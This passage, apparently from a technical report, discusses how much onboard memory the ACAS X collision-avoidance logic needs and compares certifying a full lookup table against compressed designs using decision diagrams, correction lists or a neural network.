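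How much this matters depends on the amount of memory on board. Christensen and colleagues say that ACAS X cannot run on current avionics hardware, and cite a flight management computer with 512 MB. That is far too little for the full table but enough for the plain list. The logic could also go on other hardware. Reliable Robotics, for example, has worked with Sagetech, Collins Aerospace and uAvionix on prototype collision avoidance hardware, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026).

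For a new unit, the easiest design to certify is one with enough memory to hold the full table, because the committees tested that same file and every later step that uses its scores. The other designs save memory, but each adds a decision diagram, a list of corrections or a monitor that must also be verified.

Among these designs, only a network can supply approximate scores in a few megabytes. If memory were tight enough to justify using one, rounding would be the best starting point. Engineers could run the network at every grid point, compare all five scores with the table's, and store a correction wherever the error exceeded a chosen limit. The number of corrections needed is unknown, because Jia and Rinard report only average score errors, and Christensen and colleagues dropped the scores.
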